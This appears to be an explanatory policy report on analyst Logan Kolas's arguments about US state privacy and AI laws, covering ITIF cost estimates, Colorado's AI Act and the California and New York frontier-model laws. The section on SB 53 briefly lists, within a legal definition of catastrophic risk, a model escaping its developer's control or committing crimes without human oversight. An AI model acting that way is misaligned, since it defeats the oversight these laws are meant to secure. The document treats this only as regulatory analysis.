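# Logan Kolas on US State AI Laws

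## Kolas's work in Ohio on privacy and health AI, 2021–2024

Logan Kolas is an American policy analyst and director of technology policy at the American Consumer Institute (ACI), a free-market think tank near Washington. He co-wrote ACI's *The AI Terrible Ten* (2026), which ranks what its authors consider the worst state AI policies. He argues that state AI laws raise the cost of doing business, favor large firms and duplicate existing law, and that Congress should set one national framework instead. He first developed much of that argument while writing about data privacy at a think tank in Ohio.

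Kolas is from Cincinnati and has a master's degree in applied economics from the University of Maryland. According to the author's note in his *Key Principles for State Data Privacy Laws* (2023), he began as a research associate in the trade policy center of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He then became an economic policy analyst at the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus. He was there by March 29, 2021, when the institute quoted him in its press release *New Buckeye Institute Policy Brief Outlines How Regulatory Sandboxes Can Help Attract ...*. The latest item on its *Logan Kolas* page dates from April 1, 2024. In those years he worked on state taxes, budgets and labor markets as well as technology.

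ACI, his later employer, dates from 2007. Its mission statement, on Charity Navigator's *American Consumer Institute Center for Citizen Research*, commits it to promoting consumer welfare in a free market. ACI is small. ProPublica's *American Consumer Institute Center For Citizen Research* lists its 2024 revenue as $1.48 million, nearly three times the 2018 figure. ACI does not disclose its donors, but InfluenceWatch's *American Consumer Institute Center for Citizen Research* uses tax filings to identify two past ones, the National Association of Broadcasters (2014–2019) and the R Street Institute (2016–2018), a think tank that also has the 2026 AI report on its website. SourceWatch's *American Consumer Institute* says many of ACI's listed experts also work for other free-market groups, such as the Mercatus Center and the Heartland Institute. None of this bears on whether Kolas is right,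 but without donor disclosure, outsiders cannot check whether companies with a stake in AI law pay for ACI's work.

### State law, federal law and preemption

States can pass laws on most subjects without federal approval. A state privacy law typically protects the state's residents wherever the company handling their data is located, so an Ohio retailer with enough customers in California has to follow California's rules. When many states legislate on one subject, a national firm must follow all of their differing laws, which Kolas and others call a patchwork.

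Congress can end a patchwork of state laws through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject, and courts sometimes infer preemption where a firm could not obey both laws or where the federal scheme leaves no room for a state one. Other federal laws set minimum standards that states may exceed. For example, the draft AI bill that the Institute for Family Studies (2026) describes leaves states free to give children and consumers stronger protection. A president cannot preempt state law alone. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) notes that an executive order cannot itself invalidate a state statute.

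This question has gone unresolved longest in privacy. ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* lists six broad privacy bills from 2021, none of which became law. Four would have preempted state law and two would not.

### The August 2023 brief

Twelve states had comprehensive privacy laws when the Buckeye Institute published Kolas's brief *A Federalism Opportunity in a Congressional Failure* on August 10, 2023. Kolas argues that each new state law adds its own duties, and that even small differences in wording make firms consult lawyers. Montana, for example, applied its law to firms handling the data of 50,000 consumers, where most states had chosen 100,000. Kolas concedes that the lower threshold suits a small population, but counts it as one more unique framework. Legal costs that a large company barely notices can hurt a small one. As small firms fall behind or leave,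 he argues, the market concentrates and consumers pay more for online services they now take for granted.

The second link needs qualifying because state privacy laws exempt many small firms, a point Kolas's brief mostly passes over. California's original act applied only to businesses that had more than $25 million in revenue, traded in the data of more than 50,000 residents, or earned over half their revenue from selling data. Virginia's law covers firms that handle the data of 100,000 consumers, or of 25,000 if data sales bring in more than half of revenue. Kolas's brief joins the two parts of such tests with "and", which makes the laws sound narrower than they are. These laws can still cover a small website with a lot of traffic, but they don't cover a typical local shop.

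### Where the billions come from

Kolas takes his estimates of what state privacy laws cost from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors federal preemption of those laws. In a January 2022 report, ITIF estimated the yearly cost of California's privacy law at $46 billion inside the state and $32 billion elsewhere. It also estimated that if all fifty states passed privacy laws, out-of-state costs alone would be $98 billion to $112 billion a year.

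ITIF did not add up anyone's legal bills. It gave each state a score for each year from 2003 to 2021: the number of privacy restrictions the state had passed, plus the restrictions of every other state, scaled down by the passing state's share of national retail, finance and advertising. It multiplied that score by a measure of how much each industry depends on data (the logarithm of software spending per worker). Then it ran a regression of industry profits, also in logarithms, on the resulting index, with controls for the size of the state's economy, the year and the industry. A one-point rise in the index went with a 0.39 percent fall in profits. California's act counted as ten new restrictions, and private industry in California earned $1.19 trillion in 2020, so:

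10 × 0.39% × $1.19 trillion ≈ $46 billion a year.

For the fifty-state figure, ITIF assumed that every state would pass a law within fifteen years. It assigned each law ten, four or two restrictions, depending on how strict it expected the state to be, and applied the same coefficient. The $98 billion is the out-of-state cost after five years, and the $112 billion is the cost after fifteen.

ITIF calls this kind of analysis a "rough cost projection", a qualification that Kolas does not repeat. The estimate is imprecise, with a reported standard error that implies a 95 percent range for California of about $20 billion to $73 billion. The regression also has no state fixed effects, so it does not remove lasting differences between states that are unrelated to privacy law. California has by far the largest state economy and the most restrictions, so errors in the model for very large economies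 could show up as a cost of privacy law. The multiplication above also treats one restriction as one point on the index, which is correct only if the data-dependence term averages one. Most of the statutes on ITIF's list appear to require companies to tell people about data breaches, a much lighter duty than California's act imposes.

ITIF mainly checks its result against a study for California's attorney general, which put the cost of the state's law at $55 billion. ITIF reads that as a yearly figure, but the source in Kolas's footnote calls it an "initial" cost. If that is right, the study does not confirm ITIF's result, because the $55 billion is a start-up expense and ITIF's figure recurs every year. Kolas calls it optimistic to assume that costs come mostly at the start. He cites a 2019 survey by DataGrail, a seller of privacy compliance software, in which seven in ten organizations'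 systems would not scale to meet new rules.

The most serious problem for Kolas's purposes is that the model counts restrictions rather than measuring the patchwork of differences between state laws. If Ohio copied Virginia's law word for word, the index would rise as much as if Ohio wrote a law that contradicted Virginia's. The $98–112 billion is therefore an estimate of what other states' privacy rules cost firms, and it is unknown how much of that cost comes from differences between the rules. Those differences may be modest. In *The State of Privacy*, also for ITIF, Johnson (2026) finds that the vast majority of broad state privacy laws share common provisions, although meaningful differences have emerged in definitions, rights and enforcement.

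Earlier ITIF work suggests that the cost of a privacy law depends heavily on how strict it is. McQuinn and Castro (2019), in *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law*, estimated that a single federal law modeled on Europe's or California's would cost $122 billion a year, and a more focused one about $6 billion. Those estimates also deserve caution, but if they are roughly right, most of the saving from a federal law would come from making it lenient, and much less from having one law instead of many.

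### What he wanted instead

Kolas's first choice was a federal privacy law that would preempt state laws, provided it was clear and concise and limited the power of federal agencies. In an October 2023 op-ed in The Hill, *On data privacy, look to the states and not to Europe*, he asked for a "narrowly tailored" law that would still treat health, finance and other sectors separately. He did not expect Congress to pass one. He also did not prefer federal policy on every subject. In July 2023, he had argued for letting states tailor their own visa programs for skilled immigrants.

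Without a federal law, Kolas wanted states to form interstate compacts, formal agreements under which several states enforce identical rules. States already use compacts for nursing licenses, taxation and transportation, but had never used one for privacy. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts. Kolas argues that the Supreme Court applies this requirement only to agreements that increase state power at federal expense. He says a privacy compact would not do this, but acknowledges that someone might sue. He imagined Ohio and Tennessee leading one group and California another. The number of states in each group would show Congress which model states prefer. There would still be two or three different sets of rules, but he would presumably consider that an improvement.

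Kolas argues that states without compacts should closely copy an existing law. He cites the Uniform Commercial Code as a precedent, a model statute on commercial transactions that the states adopted one by one.

Kolas also wanted an affirmative defense that would let a firm escape liability by proving that it followed the privacy framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. The Ohio Personal Privacy Act, a bill that failed, contained this provision, and Tennessee became the first state to enact it. Some critics call the defense a giveaway to business. Kolas replies that it would give firms a reason to adopt good practices, and that NIST updates its framework faster than legislatures amend statutes. His answer is reasonable, but the framework is a voluntary tool for managing risk, and it is not obvious how a court would decide whether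 a firm had complied with it. The defense is also hard to reconcile with his advice to copy other states. He says that the provisions Tennessee borrowed from the Ohio bill may be improvements but make the state "a compliance outlier".

### Europe as a warning

The October 2023 report compares American law with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, in force since May 2018. Kolas writes that the American status quo has favored businesses too heavily and lost them the public's trust, but he calls the GDPR "a disaster from the start". The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, which he regards as a kind of property right in something nobody can own. Compliance is also expensive. He cites an estimate that Fortune 500 companies spent $16 million on it in the two years before the law took effect, and mid-sized firms $550,000.

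The research he cites supports part of this. The best evidence for his claim about small firms is a 2022 working paper by Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente of Oxford. As Kolas reports it, profits fell 8.1 percent among firms exposed to the GDPR, while the largest technology companies lost nothing. His evidence on investment is weaker. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found a drop in venture funding, but their working paper came out six months after the law took effect and is titled as a study of "short-run" effects. On market concentration, Kolas cites an early version of a paper by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg. In the published version, concentration among the firms that supply websites with tracking and other tools rose 17 percent in the week after enforcement began. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among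 advertising vendors.

Kolas also exaggerates a finding in his op-ed in The Hill. His report quotes the finding that more than a thousand news sites became unavailable to visitors from the EU, but in the op-ed he writes that the law "routinely and mistakenly knocked thousands of websites offline".

A larger problem with using Europe as a warning about patchworks is that one of the GDPR's main purposes, as ITIF notes, was to harmonize the privacy laws of the EU's member countries. The harms Kolas lists came mostly from a uniform law, so they are evidence against strict privacy rules, whichever level of government sets them. He also leaves out most of the benefits of such rules. The University of Vermont's *Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) cites an IBM report in which data breaches cost organizations with high levels of noncompliance an average of $1.04 million more than those with low levels.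 This is only a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be better at both compliance and security, but a full assessment would have to weigh such evidence.

Kolas's recommendations to the states follow from his reading of Europe. He wants narrow laws enforced by attorneys general, with no private lawsuits or mandatory risk assessments. The government would need a warrant to collect consumer data from companies, and firms could charge more to people who withhold their data. Above all, he wants an opt-out system, in which companies may collect data until a person objects. He notes that when Apple made iPhone apps ask before tracking people, 94 percent of users refused, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, later lost 26 percent of its stock value in a day. For Kolas, this shows how costly privacy is and that people will take any protection that seems free. It also shows how much the default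 matters, because under an opt-out rule companies would collect a great deal of data that most people would refuse to give if asked.

### Sandboxes and health care AI

In his 2024 papers, Kolas turned to AI. A regulatory sandbox suspends some rules while a firm tests a product under supervision. Kolas had urged Ohio to create one for financial technology in 2021. The state had one when he published *A Sandbox for Everything* (2024), but it had not accepted any applicants. Only five of twenty sandboxes nationwide had attracted anyone. Kolas blames their design, because most were open to one industry and lasted two years, and they could pause only state rules, when most of the regulatory burden is federal.

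His remedy was to open Ohio's sandbox to every regulated industry or, failing that, to create the country's first sandbox for AI. He would also drop the two-year limit and automatically enroll Ohio's participants in the sandbox programs of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which would require the bureau's agreement. Kolas partly acknowledges the drawback of dropping the limit when he notes that the deadline pushes agencies to reexamine their rules. Without it, a test could become a permanent exemption for the firms admitted.

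There is some encouraging evidence from Utah, one of the two states that Kolas credits with a sandbox open to all. The Pioneer Institute's *A Better Way to Regulate*, which favors the idea, reports that the first participant there, a real estate startup, saved consumers more than $13 million, according to an estimate by the state's regulatory relief office. Ohio legislators were still considering the proposal after Kolas left the Buckeye Institute. The institute's *HB176 Will Boost Innovation of New Products and Services* (2025) supported a House bill for a universal sandbox, and its *SB90 Will Help Businesses Bring New Products to Market Safely* (2026) shows that a Senate version was before a committee in March 2026.

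Kolas wrote the health care paper, *A Healthcare World Reimagined*, with Rea Hederman Jr., a Buckeye colleague, and it was published on April 1, 2024. The Buckeye Institute (2024) presented it as a set of policy and regulatory changes to help doctors, hospitals and patients benefit from AI, which Hederman and Kolas thought already showed "great promise". The institute's *Advancing Healthcare Technology* (2025) cited the paper in arguing that AI could speed up diagnosis, data management and research, and leave doctors and nurses more time with patients. Although Kolas would later press for Congress to preempt state AI laws, in this paper he and Hederman warned against heavy-handed policy from federal and state officials alike.

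## Colorado's AI Act and the algorithmic discrimination bills, 2024–2026

In May 2024, a few weeks after Kolas and Hederman published their health care paper, Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Senate Bill 24-205 but warned that it might do harm. Legislators later postponed it, then replaced it before it took effect. The American Consumer Institute report that Kolas co-wrote ranks it first among the worst state AI policies.

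### What the act covered

The act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado Revised Statutes' *§ 6-1-1701. Definitions* (2024) defines as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected trait such as age, color or disability. The word "unlawful" matters for the argument over duplication because it means the act gave firms new duties intended to prevent discrimination that other laws already banned, without banning any new kind.

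Those duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Consumer Reports (2025) notes that businesses with fewer than 50 employees did not have to carry out risk assessments. The act also gave firms that found and fixed their own violations an affirmative defense, a type of provision Kolas had favored in privacy law.

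### An employer and its hiring software

If a Denver company with 300 employees buys software that scores résumés and interviews only the highest-scoring applicants, the software vendor is the developer and the company is the deployer. The fullest list of what each would have had to do is in *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report for the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise think tank in Colorado. Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* and SIIA's *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed* add some details.

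The vendor would have had to:

- use reasonable care to prevent known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination;
- give the employer documents on the software's intended and harmful uses, training data and limitations, and on how the vendor had tested it and dealt with possible discrimination;
- supply whatever else the employer needed for its own impact assessment;
- tell the attorney general within 90 days if the software had discriminated, or might reasonably have done so.

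The employer would have had to:

- use reasonable care as well, and keep a risk management policy that named the people and procedures for catching discrimination;
- complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the software, and keep each one for three years;
- tell applicants before scoring them that it used the software, and why, and that they could opt out of profiling;
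- explain each rejection, let the applicant correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human being;
- report any discrimination it found to the attorney general within 90 days.

An employer that did these things gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. To win a case against the employer, the attorney general would have had to overcome that presumption.

### Vague terms and paperwork

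Kolas wrote little about the act on his own. His 2024 op-ed in Governing, *The Mess States Are Making of AI Regulation*, has one sentence on it, which says that Polis lamented its possible effect on "critical technological advancements" but "signed it anyway". *AI Policy Contagion*, an R Street article he co-wrote in March 2026, makes a fuller case.

Kolas and his co-author object that terms such as "substantial factor" and "consequential decisions" are ambiguous. However, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) defined "substantial factor" during the bill's passage as something generated by an AI system that assists in making a consequential decision and could alter the outcome. The résumé software plainly meets that test. The definition is more broad than unclear, though its breadth is also a problem because many things "assist" a decision.

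Young and colleagues sorted 31 uses of AI by whether the act would cover them, and were unsure only about dating apps and software that transcribes doctors' conversations with patients. But they counted online ads and changing prices on shopping sites as covered, though neither is obviously a decision about a job, a loan, a home or anything else on the act's list. If economists studying the act could read it that widely, a cautious company lawyer might too, so Kolas has a point.

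Kolas is less convincing when he and his co-author write that the ambiguous terms prompted Governor Polis's warning. In the passages they quote from his signing statement, Polis makes a separate objection about the amount of work, citing "a complex compliance regime" and "significant, affirmative reporting requirements".

Kolas makes that objection too, calling the act's mandates "open-ended". That describes the duty of reasonable care better than the paperwork, most of which the act itemized. But the burden on small firms was a real concern at the time. Fortune (2024) reported that larger AI companies had more or less accepted the proposals, while a group of small Colorado AI companies said that only giant companies could manage them. Kolas had described the same pattern in privacy law. The exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees would have helped a small business that used hiring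 software, but a ten-person startup that sold such software would still have owed its customers all the documents required of developers.

### Whether existing law is enough

Kolas also argues that the act duplicated existing law. In the March article, he and his co-author point out that the attorneys general of Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Jersey, all Democrats, have published surveys of the laws that already apply to AI, including civil rights, consumer protection and deceptive practices laws. They add that federal law covers the same ground, and that American trial lawyers are always looking for claims to file. In *AI Regulation Is Going Off the Rails with Logan Kolas*, Ginn (2026) summarizes an interview with him in similar terms, writing that AI is not the "Wild West" and that duplicative rules bring confusion without adding safety.

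As far as the discrimination itself goes, he is right, because the act covered only what other laws already banned.

The usual reply is that people cannot use those other laws if they don't know what happened to them. In *Fighting against AI Discrimination and Overreach at the State Capitol*, written for Colorado's AFL-CIO labor federation, Forseth (2025) says that when companies use an algorithm to reject people, those people "often do not know" it. An applicant who receives a form email cannot tell whether a recruiter read her résumé or a program discarded it, and has no reason to suspect that the program marks down older applicants. The act would have required the company to tell her about the program and give her an explanation. Kolas and his co-author do not name an existing law that would require the same.

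This reply justifies the notices and explanations but not the annual impact assessments, which applicants would not normally see. The argument for assessments is that bias in software often shows up only across thousands of decisions. Each applicant sees one rejection, while the employer and the vendor have the data that would reveal a pattern. This is a reasonable argument for testing, but it doesn't establish how much documentation a legislature should require.

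The argument from existing law also depends on enforcement. Biased software will often discriminate through disparate impact, in which a practice disproportionately harms a protected group without anyone intending it. Kolas and his co-author cite Biden administration officials on the reach of federal law. Since then, President Trump has ordered federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, through Executive Order 14281 of April 2025. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. Congress has not changed the underlying employment statute, so workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. But workers who cannot afford a lawyer have lost much of the federal help available under Biden.

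Some civil rights groups thought the act was too weak. In a presentation to Colorado legislators, the ACLU listed the affirmative defense, the rebuttable presumption and "loopholes in definitions" among the act's shortcomings. The digital rights group EFF calls the act "a limited but crucial step forward".

### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

The act was originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026. A state task force studied it and, according to R Street's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret*, offered no concrete solutions in its January 2025 report. In May 2025, legislators considered a bill to amend the act. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) told them the amendments were inadequate. Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, recommended a one-year delay so that his office would not have to implement "a problematic law". The bill failed.

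Polis called a special session in August 2025. Proposals to rewrite the act stalled again, so legislators instead delayed its effective date to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group of technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a new bill.

A December 2025 executive order criticized state algorithmic discrimination laws. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged the Colorado act in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department intervened in the suit in April 2026. The suit led to a stay of enforcement, but Arnold & Porter explain that this was not a ruling on the merits. The working group's bill seemed likely to supersede the act anyway.

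Polis signed that bill, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Under the new law, the Denver employer no longer needs a risk management policy, an impact assessment or an annual review. It must still tell applicants about the software before using it on them. Rejected applicants can still ask for their personal data, correct mistakes and have a person review the decision. The vendor must still document the software's uses, limitations and categories of training data, but no longer has to document foreseeable risks of discrimination.

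The attorney general remains the only enforcer. Firms normally get 60 days to fix a violation, which can carry a penalty of up to $20,000. If the software discriminates, the vendor and the employer are each liable for their own share of the fault, but the vendor is not liable for a use it did not intend.

The new act confirms that existing state discrimination law applies when firms use these tools, and it creates no separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's legislators therefore ended up agreeing with Kolas that existing law covers the discrimination, but also accepted his opponents' argument that people need to know when these tools have influenced decisions about them.

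They did less about the vague terms. The new act drops "substantial factor" but covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, and Arnold & Porter expect the attorney general to define that phrase through rulemaking. The act also covers more kinds of technology, because its definition is not limited to AI and can include conventional scoring tools. It exempts advertising, fraud prevention and various routine uses.

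In March 2026, Kolas and his co-author wrote that many politicians were in the early stages of "buyer's remorse", which would grow along with the unintended consequences of their laws. In Colorado, some of this remorse predated the article. Polis had expressed doubts on the day he signed the law, Weiser had called it problematic a year later, and R Street had written of Colorado's "buyer's remorse" before the special session. The remorse deepened within two months of the article, as Kolas and his co-author had predicted.

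The article's reason fits less well. The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody saw what complying with it would have done. Legislators were responding to predicted costs, industry criticism and federal pressure. Predicted costs can still deter investment. Kyle Shannon, who runs a Denver group of AI enthusiasts, wrote in The Colorado Sun (2026) that companies had rethought plans to invest in the state after the act passed, citing a report from the Colorado Chamber Foundation. But legislators kept a substantial part of the act when they could have repealed it outright.

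In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law might preempt the reduced replacement as well. The FTC said the new version "poses many of the same concerns" as the original.

### The $5.5 billion estimate

Shannon's article also repeats the best-known figure in the Colorado debate, that the 2024 act could have cost the state $5.5 billion in GDP and put 30,000 jobs at risk by 2030. He attributes it only to "one estimate", which Young and colleagues at the Common Sense Institute published in August 2025. Kolas did not produce it, and neither his op-ed nor the March article uses it.

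Young and colleagues began with venture capital. They took a forecast that Colorado's GDP would grow by $28 billion in 2026 and assumed $10,426 of venture investment for every $1 million of GDP, which gives $292 million in new investment. They then borrowed a result from Jia, Jin and Wagman, whose working paper on the GDPR Kolas had cited in his privacy work. That paper found a drop of at least 17 percent in European venture deals after the law took effect. Applied to Colorado:

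17% × $292 million ≈ $50 million in lost venture investment in 2026.

Young and colleagues entered losses of this kind into REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, and projected 328 fewer jobs and $61 million less GDP in 2030. In what they called a "more likely scenario", they used the 39.6 percent fall that Jia and colleagues had found in the amount raised in an average deal, and projected 764 fewer jobs and $143 million less GDP.

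The $5.5 billion figure depends on a much larger assumption, that the act would cut the whole technology sector's contribution to Colorado's GDP growth by 40 percent. Under that assumption, the model projected 30,359 fewer jobs. Young and colleagues offer no evidence for a cut of that size. They appear to have reused the deal-size figure, but a smaller average venture deal in Europe does not imply an equal slowdown across an industry that makes up a fifth of Colorado's economy. The headline loss is nearly forty times the one in their "more likely" scenario. The summary of findings also wrongly lists $8.9 billion as lost personal income, while the body of the report gives that number as lost business sales and puts lost personal income at $4.1 billion.

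Young and colleagues' estimates for firms that use AI have a similar weakness. They assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, including finance, health care and housing, and their model projected a loss of about 40,000 jobs in 2030. They call the 1 percent "highly conservative" but did not measure it. For the hiring rules alone, they started from survey data on what companies spend on human resources and assumed that the technology part of that spending would rise by 10 percent. They estimated a direct cost of $99.4 million, with 1,480 fewer jobs and $171 million less GDP in 2030. The 10 percent is also a guess, but it applies to the kind of spending the act would have affected. None of these figures is a net cost, because they mostly leave out effects on consumers.

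The act would probably have cost Colorado something, but far less than $5.5 billion a year. There seems to be no good estimate of the amount.

### Texas, Virginia and Connecticut

Texas is the only other state where Kolas took a clear position on a bill of this kind. In late 2024, he and 23 others, most of them from free-market groups, signed a letter opposing the draft Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. In the letter, which R Street published as *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, they told legislators that the draft mirrored the approach of California and Colorado. They said it would burden small firms to the benefit of "Big Tech" and offered too little protection for open-source software. They asked Texas to copy Utah's lighter law and help current laws work for AI "rather than adding more laws".

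Texas did add a law, but a much narrower one. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, report that the version signed in June 2025, HB 149, prohibits only a few intentional harms, though it also expands the state's power to investigate companies. Lawyers disagree about its discrimination rule. Arnold & Porter read it as requiring both intent and an adverse outcome. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, read it as requiring only intent, so a company could break the law without discriminating against anyone. Under either reading, a company whose software disadvantages a group by accident would not violate the rule.

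In the March 2026 article, Kolas and his co-author list Texas among the states that "pushed Colorado's model", without mentioning how much the Texas bill had shrunk. They acknowledge the revision in their longer report, according to Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*. Texas Policy Research, which opposed the bill, presents the report as critical of the final law too.

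The same article describes algorithmic discrimination bills as a contagion. The bills spread, but few became law. Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094 in March 2025, Connecticut's SB 2 stalled after passing the state Senate that May, and bills in Georgia and Illinois modeled on Colorado's also failed, as the University of Denver notes.

Connecticut's legislators passed a different bill, SB 5, in 2026, by 131 to 17 in the House and 32 to 4 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Much of it, including its rules on chatbots and on labeling AI-generated media, is the kind of law Kolas opposes. On hiring, however, the bill amends the state's existing anti-discrimination statute. Employers cannot argue in their defense that an automated tool made the decision, and courts may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias.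 The small Colorado AI companies had proposed something similar in 2024, when they asked the state to strengthen existing discrimination law instead of passing SB 24-205.

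## Frontier model laws and the 2026 ranking of state AI policies

Colorado's act covered a wide range of companies that build or use AI for decisions about people. In 2024, California legislators debated a bill aimed at a much smaller group, the developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually identify these models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in nine or ten months.

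### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. They would also have needed a written safety protocol, a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The maximum fine for a first violation that hurt someone or threatened public safety would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

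Much of the opposition concerned open models, which outside developers can download and adapt. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that nobody would build on a model that might stop working because of the shutdown requirement, and that academic research would suffer most, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Wiener replied that amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", and that the bill would cover people who adapted a model only if they spent more than $10 million doing so.

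ACI signed a coalition letter warning of "a chilling effect on AI research and development", which the tech industry group Chamber of Progress quotes in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Kolas does not seem to have written about SB 1047 himself, and his view of frontier laws is known only from his 2026 work.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from CCIA, another industry group, says he found the bill too broad and not appropriately based on risk. Newsom also warned in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest models could miss smaller, specialized ones that were just as dangerous.

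### What the California and New York laws require

Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. By then, New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that provision away before signing the act in December. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, report that the final version copies much of SB 53 directly.

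| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Strictest duties apply to | All covered developers | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
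| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside testers and how it protects its models from theft. The law leaves these decisions to the company, but the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it.

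Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crim​e that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers must also assess models they use only internally. SB 53 protects employees who report such dangers, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

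### Whether catastrophic risk is a federal matter

In their March 2026 R Street article, Kolas and his co-author argue that states should not deal with these risks at all. They write that such risks "are best left to federal policymakers", who have more information and the security clearances needed to weigh the tradeoffs.

This argument is strongest for weapons. An official can't judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is dangerous without knowing which steps are hard and which details are still secret, and a state emergency office is unlikely to employ many people with that knowledge. Phillips-Robins and Singer, who are more favorable to the laws, say it is unclear what state governments are supposed to do with the companies' risk reports, and that neither law provides a way to analyze them.

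Under SB 53, however, the company assesses the danger, and state officials mostly check whether it published its framework, followed it and reported incidents. Little of that work requires a security clearance. Companies may redact information that would endanger national security, and California may pass incident reports to the federal government. New York's officials will have a harder job because the state's act creates an office that can write further transparency rules.

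The states' main reply is that Congress has not acted. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who supported SB 1047, wrote in Fortune (2024) that he too would prefer federal rules, but that a gridlocked Congress "makes state action indispensable". Almost two years later, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Congress was still stalled. Kolas and his co-author themselves write that "states will continue to lead" until Congress deals with the problem. Without state laws, the public would have had to rely largely on companies' voluntary commitments, and California's legislators found that some companies' reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

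Congress's inaction weakens the case for leaving this work to federal officials, though it doesn't show that the states are good at it. The state laws also make some room for federal rules. California can let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own, and New York has a similar provision.

### Small firms and the patchwork

Kolas's usual objection to state regulation, that it burdens small firms, hardly applies to these laws. Only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting their affiliates, have to write a framework. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers.

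SB 53 also does not cover a startup that adapts someone else's frontier model, unless the startup itself uses more than 10^26 operations. Li's worry about developers who build on open models therefore mostly no longer applies. The law has no shutdown requirement either.

The *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, from the American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, welcomes Hochul's amendments but still complains of a "growing patchwork of state-by-state AI regulations for small developers to navigate". It is hard to see which small developers the RAISE Act would seriously burden. Even the free-market Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, which criticizes the powers the bill gave state officials, notes its "narrow focus" on the largest developers. A better argument would be that the laws may expand. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may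 one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and the state may then need more legislation.

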